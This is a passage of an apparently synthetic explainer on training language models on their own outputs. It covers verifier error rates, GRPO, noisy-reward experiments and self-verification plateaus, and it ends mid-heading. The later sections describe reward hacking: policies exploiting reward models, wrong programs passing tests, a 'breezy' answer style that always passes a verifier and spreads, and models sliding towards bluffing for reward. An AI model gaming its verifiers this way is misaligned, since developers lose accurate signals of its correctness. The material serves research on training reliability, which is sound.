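# Self-confirmation loops and distribution drift in language models trained on their own outputs

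## Training a language model on its own outputs

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution that depends on all the preceding text. Developers first train the model on text written by people, then on worked examples of a particular task to make it good at that task. Good examples are expensive to write, and few people can write them for hard problems. In self-training, the model writes the examples instead. It attempts many problems, a procedure judges the attempts, and further training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that passed.

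The model being trained is called the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy is the probability distribution over outputs for each *prompt*, the question or instruction the model receives. A *trajectory*, or rollout, is one complete output, including its reasoning steps, any calls to outside tools and its final answer. A *verifier* scores or accepts trajectories. It can be an answer key, a suite of software tests, a second model acting as judge, or a vote among the policy's own answers. A *round* is one pass through the whole loop.

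### One round on one problem

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. She bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies, which is 8 × 12 = 96, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

The loop begins with generation. The policy receives the problem and produces several trajectories, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ from one another. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, sampled eight for each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, or about 59,800 trajectories in a round. For Beth's cookies, an invented set of eight might look like this:

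| Trajectories | Working | Answer | Matches the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | Yes |
| 5 | 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 86; 86 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | Yes |
| 6 and 7 | One dozen per batch; 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | No |
| 8 | Forgets the dozens; 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

The next step, verification, compares each final number with the answer key's 6. It accepts trajectories 1 to 5 and rejects the other three. Trajectory 5 is a *lucky guess*. Its two errors cancel out, so checking only the final number can't detect them. Cobbe and colleagues warned of such false positives, in which the verifier accepts a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. They may be common. When Zhang recomputed the arithmetic and checked the intermediate values, about 34 percent of the solutions with right answers failed. Zhang counts all of these as lucky guesses, but some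 may be sound solutions that failed only because the check relied on simple text matching.

Selection then determines which trajectories go into the training set. The simplest rule is to keep everything the verifier accepted. In Zhang's first round with an answer key, this rule kept 46,836 trajectories, about 78 percent of the total. Finally, training adjusts the model's weights to make the selected trajectories more probable. The resulting policy is somewhat more likely to convert 8 dozen into 96 cookies, but also slightly more likely to write that 8 × 12 is 86. The next round starts from this policy.

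Training a model on its own outputs can lower its accuracy when nothing judges those outputs. Zhang ran five rounds on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model that started at 80.5 percent on GSM8K's test problems. With the answer key, it finished at 85.8 percent. With no verifier, keeping one random trajectory per problem, it fell to 73.2 percent. The run without a verifier also trained on less than a sixth as many trajectories in its first round, so the comparison is not quite clean, but a shortage of data alone is unlikely to push a model below its starting score.

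### Three ways to use the verdicts

The most direct way to use the trajectories is to fine-tune on the accepted ones. Training treats each accepted trajectory as if a person had written it as an example answer, and raises the probability of every token in it. Trajectory 5 therefore counts as much as trajectory 1. Rejected trajectories are discarded, so the policy gets no signal from trajectories 6 to 8.

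Preference training uses the rejected trajectories too. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of trajectories for the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the other. With pairs based on an answer key, trajectory 1 would be chosen over trajectory 6. Zhang built a subtler kind of pair, in which both solutions have the right answer but only the chosen one passes the checks on its reasoning, so trajectory 1 would be chosen over trajectory 5. Across 4,426 such pairs, the share that the model ranked correctly rose from 46 to 63 percent, which is a real improvement, though random guessing would score 50 percent.

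Reinforcement learning works with numerical rewards, and the method that matters most here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of trajectories for one prompt, scores them, and converts each reward into an *advantage*, a number that sets the direction and strength of the push on that trajectory's probability. The formula, as the Chinese company DeepSeek gives it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is

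advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In a group of four trajectories with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The accepted trajectory gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or −0.58. Training makes the accepted trajectory more likely and the other three less likely. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four inside the variance gives +1.5 and −0.5. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division by the standard deviation, which would leave +0.75 and −0.25.

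If three of the four trajectories pass, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Each accepted trajectory then gets +0.58, and the failure gets −1.73. A success therefore counts for more when it is rare in its group. This is sensible when the verifier is right, because the model then learns more from each success on a hard problem. But the formula doesn't account for whether a reward was deserved. If all four trajectories are wrong and the verifier mistakenly accepts one, that trajectory still gets +1.73.

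When all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. A small constant in the denominator avoids division by zero. DAPO, another variant that *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* covers, discards prompts on which no trajectory succeeded. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO runs often draw far more completions per prompt than earlier methods did because an advantage is meaningful only relative to the other completions for the same prompt.

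The full method adds two restraints. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing a trajectory's probability relative to the policy that sampled it. A penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question and generated 8,192 at a time, then split them into 16 batches and trained on each in turn. By the last batch, the policy had changed 15 times since it generated the trajectories, so the data was mildly stale.

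Developers can combine these uses. DeepSeek's final R1 model went through reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on selected outputs, then reinforcement learning again.

### Where the reward comes from

The risks of self-training depend heavily on whether something outside the model determines which of its outputs are correct. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, had such an outside check. DeepSeek rewarded it for math answers that matched known ones, code that passed prepared tests, and output in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that policies learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

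In the other arrangement, the model supplies its own reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (*TTRL*, 2025) trained models on test questions without showing them the answers. They had the model generate 64 responses to each question and treated the most common final answer as correct. Responses that matched it received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. This raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent.

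The cookie problem shows why this works and where it might stop working. Five of the eight trajectories answer 6, so the vote picks 6 and accepts the same five as the answer key. Zhang found similar agreement across the whole dataset. Majority voting accepted 47,561 trajectories in the first round and the key accepted 46,836, and after five rounds accuracy was 85.1 percent with voting and 85.8 percent with the key. The model was usually right to begin with, so the vote and the key mostly agreed. But suppose five of the eight trajectories had taken a batch to be one dozen and answered 3, and only three had answered 6. The vote would pick 3. Under GRPO, each of the five wrong trajectories would get an advantage of +0.77 and each of the three right ones −1.29, so training would make the correct solution less likely. With an answer key, training on the same eight trajectories would make it more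 likely.

Many other verifiers fall between an answer key and a majority vote. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), ranks them by reliability. Formal verifiers, such as programs that check each step of a mathematical proof, rank highest. They are sound by construction, so a loop can run against them indefinitely without accepting a false proof. Tests and compilers come next. Their results are accurate for what they run, but code can pass every test and still be wrong. *Rate or Fate?* by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) adds that harder programming problems tend to have sparser tests, and that models increasingly write these tests.

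Learned judges, which are either reward models trained to predict quality or language models asked to grade, are less reliable than tests. They make mistakes, and a search for high scores will find outputs they overrate. Cobbe and colleagues observed this without any training of the policy. When they used a learned verifier to pick the best of many candidate solutions, performance improved up to about 400 candidates, then declined. They attributed the decline to wider searches finding solutions that the verifier wrongly scored highly. The least reliable signals are the model's own confidence and its agreement with itself, which are the easiest to obtain and to game.

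An answer key doesn't fit neatly into this ordering, because it checks the final answer as strictly as a proof checker but doesn't check the reasoning. Chen and colleagues observe that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement tends to follow their ordering, but they call this "a qualitative pattern", "not a measured law", so it doesn't guarantee that every test suite beats every judge. Methods lower in the ordering remain in use because they cover tasks that the stricter ones can't. Essays have no proof checker, and most questions have no answer key.

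### The first loops and an older worry

The present form of the loop goes back to *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, a few examples of written-out reasoning, had it answer thousands of questions in that style, and fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. For questions the model got wrong, they revealed the answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. In each round, they started again from the original model and trained it on the newly collected data to avoid overfitting. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy reached 72.5 percent, against 36.6 for the same model with example reasoning in its prompt and 73.0 for a fine-tuned model about thirty times larger. Zelikman and colleagues also suggested that a majority vote might replace the answer key, as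 Zuo and colleagues did three years later.

Concern about such loops is older than STaR. In pseudo-labelling, a technique from image classification, a network predicts labels for unlabelled images and then trains on its own predictions. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) showed that the network fits its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them, an effect known as confirmation bias. With only 500 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling left an error rate of 52.4 percent. Blending pairs of images and their labels, and guaranteeing at least 16 truly labelled images in every batch of 100, cut that to 13.7 percent. A steady supply of correct labels therefore reduces the bias, at least in that setting. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels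 in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the term "pseudo-labels" to language model answers chosen by vote, and identifies the lack of a formal account of when they are reliable as an obstacle to designing such methods well.

STaR ran into two problems that later loops have inherited. The first is that wrong outputs get accepted. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature to collect more data, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the models trained on them were worse. On arithmetic, the written working degenerated into nonsense. They also noticed that, without the original examples in the prompt, the model's reasoning moved further from those examples over successive rounds. This points to the second problem, which can arise even when every accepted trajectory is correct. Each update changes the policy but not the trajectories already collected,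 so after enough updates the data no longer match the model that is learning from them.

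## How a weak verifier is measured and when its errors matter

Almost every verifier accepts some wrong outputs. The share of wrong outputs in the accepted training data depends on the verifier's error rates and on how often the policy is right before filtering.

A *false positive* is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a right output that it rejects. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of right outputs that the verifier accepts, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Their difference, TPR − FPR, is *Youden's index*, or J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones.

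### From error rates to training data

A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 has a J of 0.7. If a policy writes 1,000 outputs and 300 are right, the verifier accepts 270 of the right outputs and 140 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 66 percent of the accepted data is right. If only 50 of the 1,000 outputs are right, the same verifier accepts 45 right outputs and 190 of the 950 wrong ones, so only about 19 percent of the accepted data is right. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second set contains more wrong outputs.

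The general rule is simplest in odds, the number of right outputs for every wrong one. If a share p of the outputs is right, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p). Verification keeps a fraction TPR of the right outputs and a fraction FPR of the wrong ones, so

odds among accepted outputs = p ÷ (1 − p) × TPR ÷ FPR.

This verifier therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5. If training made the policy reproduce the accepted data exactly, each further round would multiply the odds by 4.5 again.

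| Policy right at the start | Accepted data right, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 90% | 98% |
| 5% | 19% | 52% | 83% |

By this arithmetic, even the weaker policy recovers within three rounds, provided the verifier's errors are independent from one round to the next. If the verifier made the same errors on the same outputs every round, it would accept everything that survived the first round, and the data would stay at 66 or 19 percent correct.

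Tests of nearly the same quality can produce a usable dataset or one that is mostly wrong, depending on the model's starting accuracy. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, had Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, write programs for two collections of competition problems, and checked them with the few public tests supplied with each problem. The tests caught 91 percent of the wrong programs on one collection, CodeContests, and 88 percent on the other, TACO. Yet 21 percent of the accepted programs were wrong on CodeContests and 64.5 percent on TACO. These rates imply that the model was right about 25 percent of the time on CodeContests and 6 percent on TACO.

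A failed test proves that a program is wrong, so Xu and colleagues tried training on rejections alone. Their method makes rejected outputs less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. Across five benchmarks, it raised the share of problems Qwen3-4B solved within 16 attempts from 46.9 to 52.9 percent. GRPO with the same verifiers reached 48.9 percent.

### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

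The odds rule describes fine-tuning on accepted outputs. GRPO also learns from rejected ones and rescales every reward by the spread of its group, so it needs a calculation of its own, which Rad and colleagues supplied in January 2026. They consider one prompt at a time and sort the policy's outputs into good and bad. A good output earns an average reward of TPR and a bad one an average of FPR, so the difference between them is J. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which makes the difference in average advantage J ÷ σ. Writing b for the share of bad outputs and η for the learning rate, they obtain

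rate of change of b = −η × (J ÷ σ) × b² × (1 − b)².

The product b(1 − b) enters once because GRPO compares good outputs with bad ones and learns little when either kind is scarce. It enters again because the model converts internal scores into probabilities, and a change in score hardly moves a probability already close to 0 or 1. Learning is therefore slow on prompts the policy almost always or almost never gets right. With a perfect verifier, it is fastest when the policy is right half the time. If the policy never produces a good output, b stays at 1 however good the verifier is.

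Every other factor in the equation is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of bad outputs falls or rises. When J is positive, the share shrinks towards zero. When J is zero, the share only drifts randomly. When J is negative, bad outputs spread until they replace the good ones. As long as J stays positive, a lower value slows the decline but doesn't change the end result. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", and estimate that a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one.

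They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They treated the verdicts of a full test suite as correct, then randomly flipped them at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight trajectories per prompt. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

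| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear, although overlong answers may have contributed to the collapse at J = −0.1. A failing model can start to write answers that exceed the length limit, and the software scores those as zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J further. The claim about where training ends up has much weaker support. After two passes through the data, the noisy runs were still behind the clean one, and Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where the curves would end.

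The two runs with J at 0.3 also ended with different results, with false positives doing more harm than false negatives. The odds rule gives one reason. A verifier that accepts 30 percent of right programs and no wrong ones yields a small dataset with no wrong programs, while one that accepts every right program and 70 percent of the wrong ones improves the odds by a factor of only 1.4. GRPO's equation also favors the first verifier, because its σ is smaller. At 12.8 percent accuracy, σ is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so learning should be about 2.3 times as fast with the first verifier.

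That advantage holds only while the policy is mostly wrong. The two values of σ are equal when the policy is right half the time, and above that point false negatives do more harm. This may explain why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports an apparently contradictory result, in which false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did for two smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. Grade-school problems are much easier than competition programming, so those models may have been right more than half the time for more of their training. The same experiments count against "rate, not fate" as a practical guide, because sampling more trajectories per prompt brought sharply diminishing returns and didn't close the gap with clean training.

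The theory assumes a simpler setting than most training runs. It assumes that updates are small and that every group is freshly sampled from the current policy, and it omits the penalty that keeps a policy near its reference model. Rad and colleagues show that when they add the penalty, the policy settles at an intermediate share of bad outputs, where the reward and the penalty balance. That share depends on J, so with the penalty, a noisier verifier leaves a worse policy however long training lasts. The equation allows TPR and FPR to change during training, but the experiments held them fixed.

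The assumption in the theory with the widest consequences is that the chance of a mistaken verdict depends only on whether the output is right or wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors random noise and contrasts them with systematic errors, which depend on the specific prompt and output, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. With random noise, every wrong program is equally likely to pass, so the policy gains nothing by replacing one kind of wrong program with another.

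### How much random noise training tolerates

Even when the noise is random, experiments differ on how much it harms training. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. They reversed every reward for a random share of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. With 40 percent of questions reversed, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent with clean rewards. Training failed only when 50 percent of questions were reversed.

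These results fit the theory better than the headline figure suggests. Reversing 40 percent of rewards gives a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, which still leaves J at 0.2. J reaches zero exactly where training failed. The effect also depends on whether rewards are reversed for whole questions or for individual outputs. Lv and colleagues chose whole questions because they expected flips on individual outputs to do little harm, but Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) later found the opposite with programming tasks. Flipping up to 15 percent of whole groups kept the best reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10 percent of individual outputs lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

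Another experiment by Lv and colleagues makes this tolerance of noise harder to interpret. They rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked its answers, yet accuracy still peaked at 70.21 percent before falling. Much of the gain on this model evidently came from bringing out skills it already had, which hardly requires an accurate reward. Llama-3.1-8B, which reasons less well, tolerated noise poorly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that Llama's training collapsed when 30 percent of rewards were reversed. J was then 0.4, so the theory predicts only slower learning.

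Gupta and Joshi also cite experiments by Shao and colleagues (2026) in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. One suspected cause is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark in training. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. A random reward has a J of zero, so gains by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 are poor evidence that a weak verifier was good enough.

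*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that noise did more damage. One of its examples of a false negative is a checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3. According to Gupta and Joshi, uncorrected noise lowered final accuracy in these experiments and also hurt abilities outside the training task. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 73.9 to 43.9 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Cai and colleagues adjusted the training updates for the verifier's error rates in two ways. One version needs both the false positive and false negative rates, while the other, the forward correction, needs only the false negative rate. Both improved on uncorrected training, and Cai and colleagues found the forward correction more stable under heavy noise. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction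 as effectively a change in the learning rate, which would mean that at least some of the disagreement is about training speed.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026), which also models errors as random flips, reports the largest losses. Gupta and Joshi put those losses at 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, and attribute them partly to the set-up. The runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the reference model, but no clipping, and restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums of decimal numbers and found that moderate random noise delayed learning but had no significant effect on the final result. Together, these results suggest that random noise does little harm when the model is strong, the run is long and the penalty is weak. When the training budget is fixed, however, a delay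 in learning leaves the model worse at the end of the run.

### Error rates of real verifiers

Verifiers used in practice differ in how often they err and in which direction. Most of the measurements below come from Gupta and Joshi's synthesis and are cited with their original studies.

*Answer matchers*, programs that compare a final answer with a key, mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that at least 99 percent of the math answers these programs accepted were correct. But the programs accepted only 86 to 93 percent of correct math answers on average, and only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers to general science questions. *TinyV* (2026) examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5 percent were correct, most of them rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

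A checker's settings affect its error rate as much as the choice of program does. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical value, so any rejection is known to be an error without human review. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same rewrites. The audit also found that one checker always accepts an answer that is off by one when the correct number is 10,000 or more.

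Unit tests usually err in the other direction and accept incorrect programs, because a program can be wrong in ways that no test examines. When Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) expanded the tests of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, to 80 times their original number, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9 percent. Rajan (2026) searched deliberately for incorrect repairs to real software that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and found them for 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks. This figure measures how often a loophole exists, and an ordinary policy would find one less often. In the same audit, 61.9 percent of the tests written by a language model had the opposite defect and rejected the known correct repair.

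Model judges tend to lean towards accepting, with some exceptions. In the table below, the error rates for the answer matcher, the reward model and the language model judge come from the synthesis. The error rates in the two rows for Xu and colleagues follow from the figures in their study. The last column applies the odds rule to a policy that is right 5 percent of the time.

| Verifier | Measured by | False negative rate | False positive rate | J | Accepted data right |
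|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher, MATH-500 | Cai and colleagues | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 | 100% |
| Public tests, TACO | Xu and colleagues | 0% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 30% |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM | El Mansouri and colleagues | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 | 62% |
| Language model judge, MATH-500 | Cai and colleagues | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B judging itself, OlympiadBench | Xu and colleagues | 0.5% | 87.5% | 0.12 | 6% |

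The reward model and the language model judge have similar values of J, but on hard problems the reward model would produce mostly correct data and the judge mostly incorrect data. J alone is therefore a poor guide when fine-tuning on accepted outputs, and a low FPR is worth many false negatives. However, the reward model's figures come from test sets with artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to reject than a policy's natural mistakes. In the bottom row, Qwen3-4B checked its own solutions to olympiad problems and caught only one in eight of the wrong ones. About half of its solutions were correct, and keeping only the solutions it accepted would have raised that share by about three percentage points.

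Accuracy on a fixed set of examples only roughly predicts how a judge will affect training. In *VerifyBench* (2026), Yan and colleagues found that judges with an accuracy of 81 percent or less left a policy worse than it started, while those at 92 percent or more improved it. A judge's accuracy also depends on whose work it is judging, so a verifier can become weaker as the policy improves, even if the verifier itself doesn't change. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that as the model writing the solutions became stronger, the FPR of a judge without an answer key (the share of wrong solutions it accepted) rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The same judge wrongly rejected 0.6 percent of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems and 49 percent on the hardest.

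### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's outputs improve when it checks its own work. Their measure, the *generation-verification gap*, is the average quality of the outputs after filtering or reweighting them by the verifier's scores, minus their average quality before. The verifier can also be a different model.

Their worked example is a question about Weng, who earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. The model writes five answers, of which three correctly give $10, so its accuracy is 60 percent. The verifier accepts two of the correct answers and one wrong answer that adds an imaginary bonus. Two of three accepted answers are right, or 66.7 percent, and the gap is 6.7 points. In the terms used above, TPR is 2/3, FPR is 1/2 and J is 1/6. For a single prompt and a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the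 definitions combine into

gap = p × (1 − p) × J ÷ share of outputs accepted,

which here is 0.6 × 0.4 × 1/6 ÷ 0.6, or 0.067. The gap is positive exactly when J is, and it vanishes when a model is always right or always wrong. Because a nearly perfect model has little room to improve, Song and colleagues also compute a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the distance to a perfect score. In Weng's case that is 6.7 out of a possible 40 points, or about 17 percent.

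They measured the gap in several families of models before any fine-tuning, usually with 128 answers per question. With some ways of asking for a verdict, such as having the model reason first and then give a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. Small models often had no gap or a negative one, even when they solved a fair number of problems. Some medium-sized models had a positive gap when they reasoned before judging, but none when they only labelled answers correct or incorrect. If a model seems unable to improve itself, the cause may therefore be a poor prompt for verification.

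Pairing different models separates the ability to generate answers from the ability to verify them. When the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, labelled the GSM8K answers of the smallest, with 0.5 billion, filtering raised the accuracy of those answers by 24.9 points. When the smallest model labelled the largest model's answers, filtering lowered their accuracy by 4.1 points. Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch, as Zhou and colleagues also found.

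A task that is easier to check than to solve in principle doesn't necessarily produce a gap either. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it. Sudoku solutions should be easy to check, but only the largest models gained anything from filtering on four-by-four puzzles. Their gains were large. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8 percent of the puzzles without filtering, and filtering added 17 points.

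Song and colleagues then repeated the loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models, retraining each model on the answers it had accepted from itself. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. Part of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format rather than from verification. In the odds calculation earlier in this section, the verifier multiplied the odds by 4.5 in every round. A model that judges itself can't sustain this, because the mistakes it can recognise disappear first, leaving those it accepts as correct.

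### A model of the plateau

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn this levelling-off into a pair of equations. They describe a model by two kinds of uncertainty. Solver uncertainty, U_s, is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to a response it samples, so confident responses score low. Verifier uncertainty, U_v, is the same quantity for the best of several responses, which the model picks by discarding those it rates poorly and taking the one it is most confident in. Training on the picks lowers both, and the model assumes that

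rate of change of U_s = −αE and rate of change of U_v = −βE,

where α is larger than β, so the solver improves faster and catches up. E is a driving force that grows with the gap G = U_s − U_v, by analogy with potential energy in physics. Sun and colleagues approximate it by a straight line, E = kG − c. The gap then shrinks exponentially towards c ÷ k, a remainder that need not be zero, and the solver's total improvement is

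α ÷ (α − β) × (starting gap − c ÷ k).

For example, if α is twice β, the solver gains twice the amount by which the gap can close. A model that starts with a wider gap can improve more, and a model will soon stop improving if the responses it picks are hardly better than its ordinary ones.

Over ten passes of self-training, exponential curves explained more than 90 percent of the variation in the uncertainties of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 30.3 to 45.1 percent on the MATH dataset and from 73.4 to 88.5 percent on GSM8K. The fit is modest evidence for the mechanism, because many processes that level off look exponential, and Sun and colleagues chose the equations' form to match observed behaviour.

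Uncertainty is also a risky proxy for ability. It fell as accuracy rose in these experiments, but it would fall just as smoothly if a model became more confident in wrong answers, and the equations would not distinguish the two cases.

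## How a model learns patterns that only look correct

Real verifiers mostly make systematic errors rather than random ones. A test suite leaves out certain inputs, or a language model judge overrates certain phrases, so the same kinds of wrong output pass every time. Training makes those outputs more common, which raises the verifier's error rate even though the verifier hasn't changed.

### A rare style that always passes

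Suppose a model answers arithmetic problems in two styles. In 99 percent of its outputs, it calculates carefully and is right 60 percent of the time. In the other 1 percent, it gives a breezy answer without working, which is right 2 percent of the time. The verifier always judges careful answers correctly but accepts every breezy one.

Of 10,000 outputs, the verifier accepts all 5,942 that are right (5,940 careful answers and 2 breezy ones) and 98 of the 4,058 that are wrong. Its FPR is about 2.4 percent and its J (TPR minus FPR) is about 0.98, higher than that of any real verifier measured above. More than 98 percent of the accepted outputs are right.

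But training favors the style with the higher average reward, and breezy answers average 1.0 while careful ones average 0.6. In a GRPO group with one breezy answer, four correct careful answers and three wrong careful ones, the breezy answer and the correct careful ones each get an advantage of +0.77. The wrong ones get −1.29 each, so the careful answers average −0.11. Fine-tuning on accepted outputs has a similar effect. If the model's mix of styles matches the accepted data after each round, and accuracy within each style stays the same, every round multiplies the odds of the breezy style by 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67.

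| Rounds | Breezy answers | Outputs accepted | Outputs right | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 59% | 2.4% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 11% | 65% | 53% | 24% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 63% | 85% | 24% | 80% | 0.20 |
| 15 | 96% | 98% | 5% | 98% | 0.02 |

J never falls below zero, so the random-noise theory of Rad and colleagues would predict that the share of wrong outputs shrinks in every round. But the theory assumes that the chance of a mistaken verdict depends only on whether the output is right or wrong. That assumption fails in this example, because wrong answers always pass if they are breezy and never pass if they are careful. Averaging over both kinds hides this difference, and the policy can shift from one kind to the other.

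Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens in general. Like the example, they assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a right output. If q is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, they find that q grows at a given moment exactly when

leakage + q × d² > 0.

Here d is the distance between the direction of weight change that makes accepted errors more likely and the direction that makes correct outputs more likely. Leakage is positive if moving the model from rejected outputs towards correct ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it holds accepted errors back. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so accepted errors can lead to more accepted errors. However, the directions change during training, so growth at one moment doesn't guarantee growth later.

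Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer can't detect the problem from the training record alone. With the same verifier, the record contains the same prompts, outputs and rewards whether all the accepted outputs are right or some are wrong. Of the figures in the table, a developer with no other source of correct answers would see only the acceptance rate, which climbs from 60 to 98 percent and looks like success.

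The example favours collapse by assuming that careful answers never improve. If the model's calculation improved faster than its style changed, careful answers would soon earn almost 1.0 too, and the breezy style would lose its advantage. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a contest of this kind in *Honesty Is a Race*. They asked a model whether a statement followed from a set of logical rules. Saying yes always earned at least a modest reward, even when the true answer was no. The model could also say no and attempt a proof, which earned more, but only if a checker accepted the proof.

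Bottman and Oblomkov compared this reward with a lottery that rewarded attempted proofs at random, at the model's initial success rate, so that both had the same expected reward at the start. In one setting, the expected reward for an honest attempt was initially 95 percent of that for a bluff. All four runs with the checker slid towards bluffing and then recovered, ending with honest answers on 68 to 85 percent of the test problems. All the lottery runs collapsed. Only the checker's rewards increased as the proofs got better, which gave honest attempts a chance to become more rewarding than bluffing. On a harder version, where the initial figure was 92 percent, none of three runs with the checker recovered within 160 steps.

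### Delay, plateau and collapse

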